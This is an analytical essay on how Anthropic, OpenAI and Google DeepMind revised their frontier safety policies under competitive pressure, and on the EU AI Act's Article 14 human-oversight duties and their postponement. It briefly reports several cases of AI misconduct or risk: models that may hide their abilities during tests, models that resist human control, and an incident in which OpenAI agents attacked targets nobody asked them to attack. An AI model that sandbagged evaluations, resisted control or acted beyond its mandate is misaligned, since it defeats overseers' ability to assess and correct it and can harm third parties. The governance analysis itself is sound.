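Anthropic built its first policy on if-then commitments. If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping people make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place or hold the model back. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 barred the company from releasing any model it still rated "high" risk after adding safeguards, and from further developing any model it still rated "critical". Google DeepMind promised less in its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, which named the capabilities that would concern the company and described possible safeguards but did not commit it to a particular response.

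The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records changes in both directions.

| Date | Main loosening | Main tightening | Reason given for the loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full assessments up to six months apart instead of three; fewer tests fixed in advance | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones, and fixed methods went out of date |
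| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Needless complexity |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None | The dangers in question did not depend much on stolen models |
| February 2026 | No general promise to hold a model back until safeguards are ready | Regular risk reports, a public roadmap and some outside review | A company that paused alone might make the world less safe |
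| April 2026 | None | A trust with power over the board may demand outside review | None needed |
| July 2026 | Fewer staff see the full risk reports; narrower threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted something | Secrecy, and a threshold that had proved hard to define |

Anthropic cited rivals only for the February 2026 loosening. Its reasons in 2024 were closer to operational pressure, although slower testing can also be better. In May 2025, the month it first applied the security standard, it also relaxed it. The timing may look suspicious, but the company gave the specific reason that it thought people were more likely to trick a model into giving dangerous help than to steal the model.

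The other two companies also loosened some commitments and tightened others. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk but began to study whether models could hide their abilities during tests. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added risks from manipulation and from models that resist human control, and extended its safety reviews to some models that only its own staff would use.

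### Clauses tied to rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to lower its safeguards against a particular kind of risk if another developer released a system with high risk of that kind and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

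Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned that key commitments might change if other developers did not follow similar ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made this exception the normal practice. It separates the plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

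Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained that risk, it must wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the race model predicts the weakest precautions. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

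OpenAI and Anthropic also treat uncertainty differently. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic must delay only if it can establish that its rivals are behind or careful, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so the outcome could depend on this difference in many cases.

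Competition has also led Anthropic to add approvers. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve each risk report. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect most of the board, must also approve the report. This is weaker than approval by a regulator because, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

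### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The disclosure appeared in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for prospective investors. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement.

To meet the threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, doubled progress is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). It must also be plausible that AI's contribution to research explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

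Anthropic based its decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do. The decision is therefore consistent with a document it had published a day earlier, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

A company that acts when it expects faster progress can put checks in place earlier than one that waits for evidence, which comes only after the research is done. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

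But outsiders find expectations harder to check. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts from the public because they might help other AI developers, which limited what the public could check.

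Anthropic also changed what happens when it reaches the threshold. Its 2025 policy had a similar threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, and the company still promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. The current policy calls for comprehensive records of AI development, ambitious security research, tests of model behaviour and published reports on the results, but it does not require the company to stop.

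Some of the remaining duties may not have taken effect yet. The promises to delay and the firmest requirement for outside review depend on a model being "highly capable," meaning that it crosses the threshold. Anthropic has announced that its expected progress meets the threshold, but not that any existing model does. In the filing, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

### Did competition cause the 2026 rewrite?

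Anthropic's own explanation is the best evidence that competition led it to ease its safety restrictions. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company did not argue that the stricter safeguards were unnecessary, and it still recommends them to the whole industry. This fits the race model, in which teams knowingly cut safety.

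However, no particular rival's release seems to have prompted the change. Anthropic was preparing for a situation in which one developer paused while careless ones carried on, which it wrote had "not yet arisen".

Anthropic (2026) gave two other reasons in its announcement of the new policy. The political climate had turned against regulation, so the company could no longer count on governments to get its rivals to adopt similar measures. It also could not tell whether some models had crossed its thresholds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* provides outside support for the second reason. It reports that models had passed most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy by February 2026. The company therefore based its judgement of one model mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

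Poor measurement is a good reason to change a test, but it does not explain why a company should stop promising to hold back a model that clearly fails. The fact that some safeguards are too difficult for one company does not explain it either. Anthropic cited a security standard, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, that experts at the RAND research institute consider currently impossible to meet. A company without rivals could have waited until it became possible, but competition, or at least the fear of it, made waiting seem like a disadvantage.

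Critics suspect that Anthropic had financial reasons for the rewrite. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* discusses it alongside the company's growth from a valuation of about $4 billion in 2023 to its plan to sell shares to the public. A promise to stop development might well worry investors, but mainly because they would fear losing customers to rivals, so this explanation is hard to separate from competition. In the same month, however, Anthropic refused to drop its contract limits in the Pentagon dispute, so it was not simply abandoning every commitment that might lose it business.

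Conviction probably mattered too. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year and thought the old approach of making specific commitments was a mistake. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made those commitments. People may feel less bound by promises they inherited.

The rewrite fits the definition of erosion in one important respect, because Anthropic had no evidence that its models needed less checking when it dropped the promise to hold them back. The risk reports and outside review it added may partly make up for this, but they mostly inform people about a risk rather than prevent the company from taking it.

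### Would stopping alone make AI safer?

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says the careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models and to influence policy. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' help.

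Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company that succeeds leads others to raise their standards. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first one. This is evidence of influence, but companies can also copy a rival that loosens its commitments.

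The argument that a careful company makes the world safer by competing depends on quantities nobody has measured. Suppose the company's models add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, and its rivals' models add ten. The company makes the world safer only if it reduces its rivals' share by more than two points, for instance through research they copy or laws it helps pass. If its success also makes rivals hurry, it must offset that added risk too. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

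The most serious problem is that every developer can point to its rivals to justify weaker safeguards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all written that rivals' conduct may affect their own precautions. Each could then weaken its safeguards because it expects the others to, even if they would all prefer stricter rules. A promise that lapses when a rival moves ahead also does little to reassure that rival.

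Some critics object more to the broken promise than to the new policy. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on the old commitments in making important decisions. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave the impression that it had bound itself, although it had always kept the right to revise its policy. Readers of the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disputed whether the original idea had included one company pausing alone. The original wording was that models would be delayed "if needed", and one reader thought it would be odd to take this to mean "unless other groups are not also delaying".

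*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. An unrealistic promise misleads the public, but a company that withdraws one publicly makes it easier for others to do the same.

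In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. Amodei was worried about AI that speeds up its own development, and about an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He committed Anthropic to one unilateral step, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, but said some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

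Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of some of the largest rival companies soon backed the call. We would expect this if they all felt trapped in a race, though endorsing a slowdown that has not begun requires little of them. Trent (2026) offers a less generous reading in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, in which slowing frontier development protects the companies already in the lead.

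*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the end of the month on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised part of its terms as "police yourselves". Amodei said the accord advocated steps like his own across the industry. In November he went further and proposed a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz read Anthropic as having just told investors that it would lose to its rivals without such self-improvement. The two positions are compatible, since a company that thinks it would lose by stopping alone has good reason to ask for a law that stops everyone.

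### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has already written human oversight into a law that binds competitors equally. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as some of those used in courts and in decisions about access to education. Their developers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The degree of oversight must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

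- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer could not meet this requirement by assigning a junior clerk who is not allowed to overrule the software.

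Most of this is on-the-loop oversight, since Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The exception is systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two qualified people have separately verified and confirmed it. This resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons but also requires each person to check separately. However, the EU or a member state may exempt police, border and asylum authorities if it considers the requirement disproportionate. Some of the officials under the most operational pressure may therefore not have to follow it.

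Article 14's mention of automation bias shows that lawmakers knew of the research, but awareness of the bias may not help much. The programmers in the coding experiment missed most of the hidden errors despite a warning. The article sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee and no minimum rate at which overseers must catch mistakes.

The requirement suits AI agents less well than systems that give a person a single recommendation. An overseer can disregard a recommended exam mark before anyone acts on it, but may not see an agent's email until the agent has sent it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system whose boundaries and risks stay fairly stable after release, whereas agents adapt and act across many settings. They also warn that the Act leaves much of the detail to technical standards that industry helps write, which could weaken the requirements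 for agents.

California has a narrower law with a firmer approval requirement. Since January 2025, health insurers there may not let an AI tool deny care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified health professional must make that decision. Because this applies to every insurer the law covers, none can gain an advantage by openly dropping the human decision. An insurer could still gain one by rushing the doctors.

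### The postponement

Article 14 does not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems in June 2026, about five weeks before the first were due to start.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as education and justice | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products that other safety laws cover, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

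The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025. It argued that the technical standards were late, so companies did not yet know exactly how to comply. It also presented the delay as part of a wider effort to cut costs and make European business more competitive. In a 2024 report, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in technology and partly blamed regulation. Digital-rights groups objected that the delay would leave people without the Act's protections for longer.

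It is hard to say how much competition contributed to the delay, because late standards would have been a problem even without rivals. The Commission first proposed linking the starting dates to the completion of the standards, with final deadlines in case they took too long. Lawmakers instead made those deadlines the fixed starting dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will no longer start early if the standards are ready early. If missing standards had been the only concern, the Commission's version would have addressed it more precisely.

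The Act also covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in Europe, which weakens the competitiveness argument there. An American firm offering exam-marking software to French schools would face the same duties as a French one. European firms still have a reasonable complaint. They usually make more of their sales at home, so compliance costs affect more of their business, while an American or Chinese rival can develop and test a product elsewhere first.

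Like Anthropic's rewrite, the EU's postponement did not rest on evidence that less oversight was needed. The duties had never applied, so nobody knew from experience what they cost or prevented. Unlike Anthropic, the EU kept the requirement and set a date for it to take effect. The change also took about seven months of public debate, whereas Anthropic's policy lets the company publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

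For some systems, the delay could last much longer than 16 months. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers later change the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A company that releases hiring software in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years without having to comply with Article 14, as long as it makes no significant design changes.
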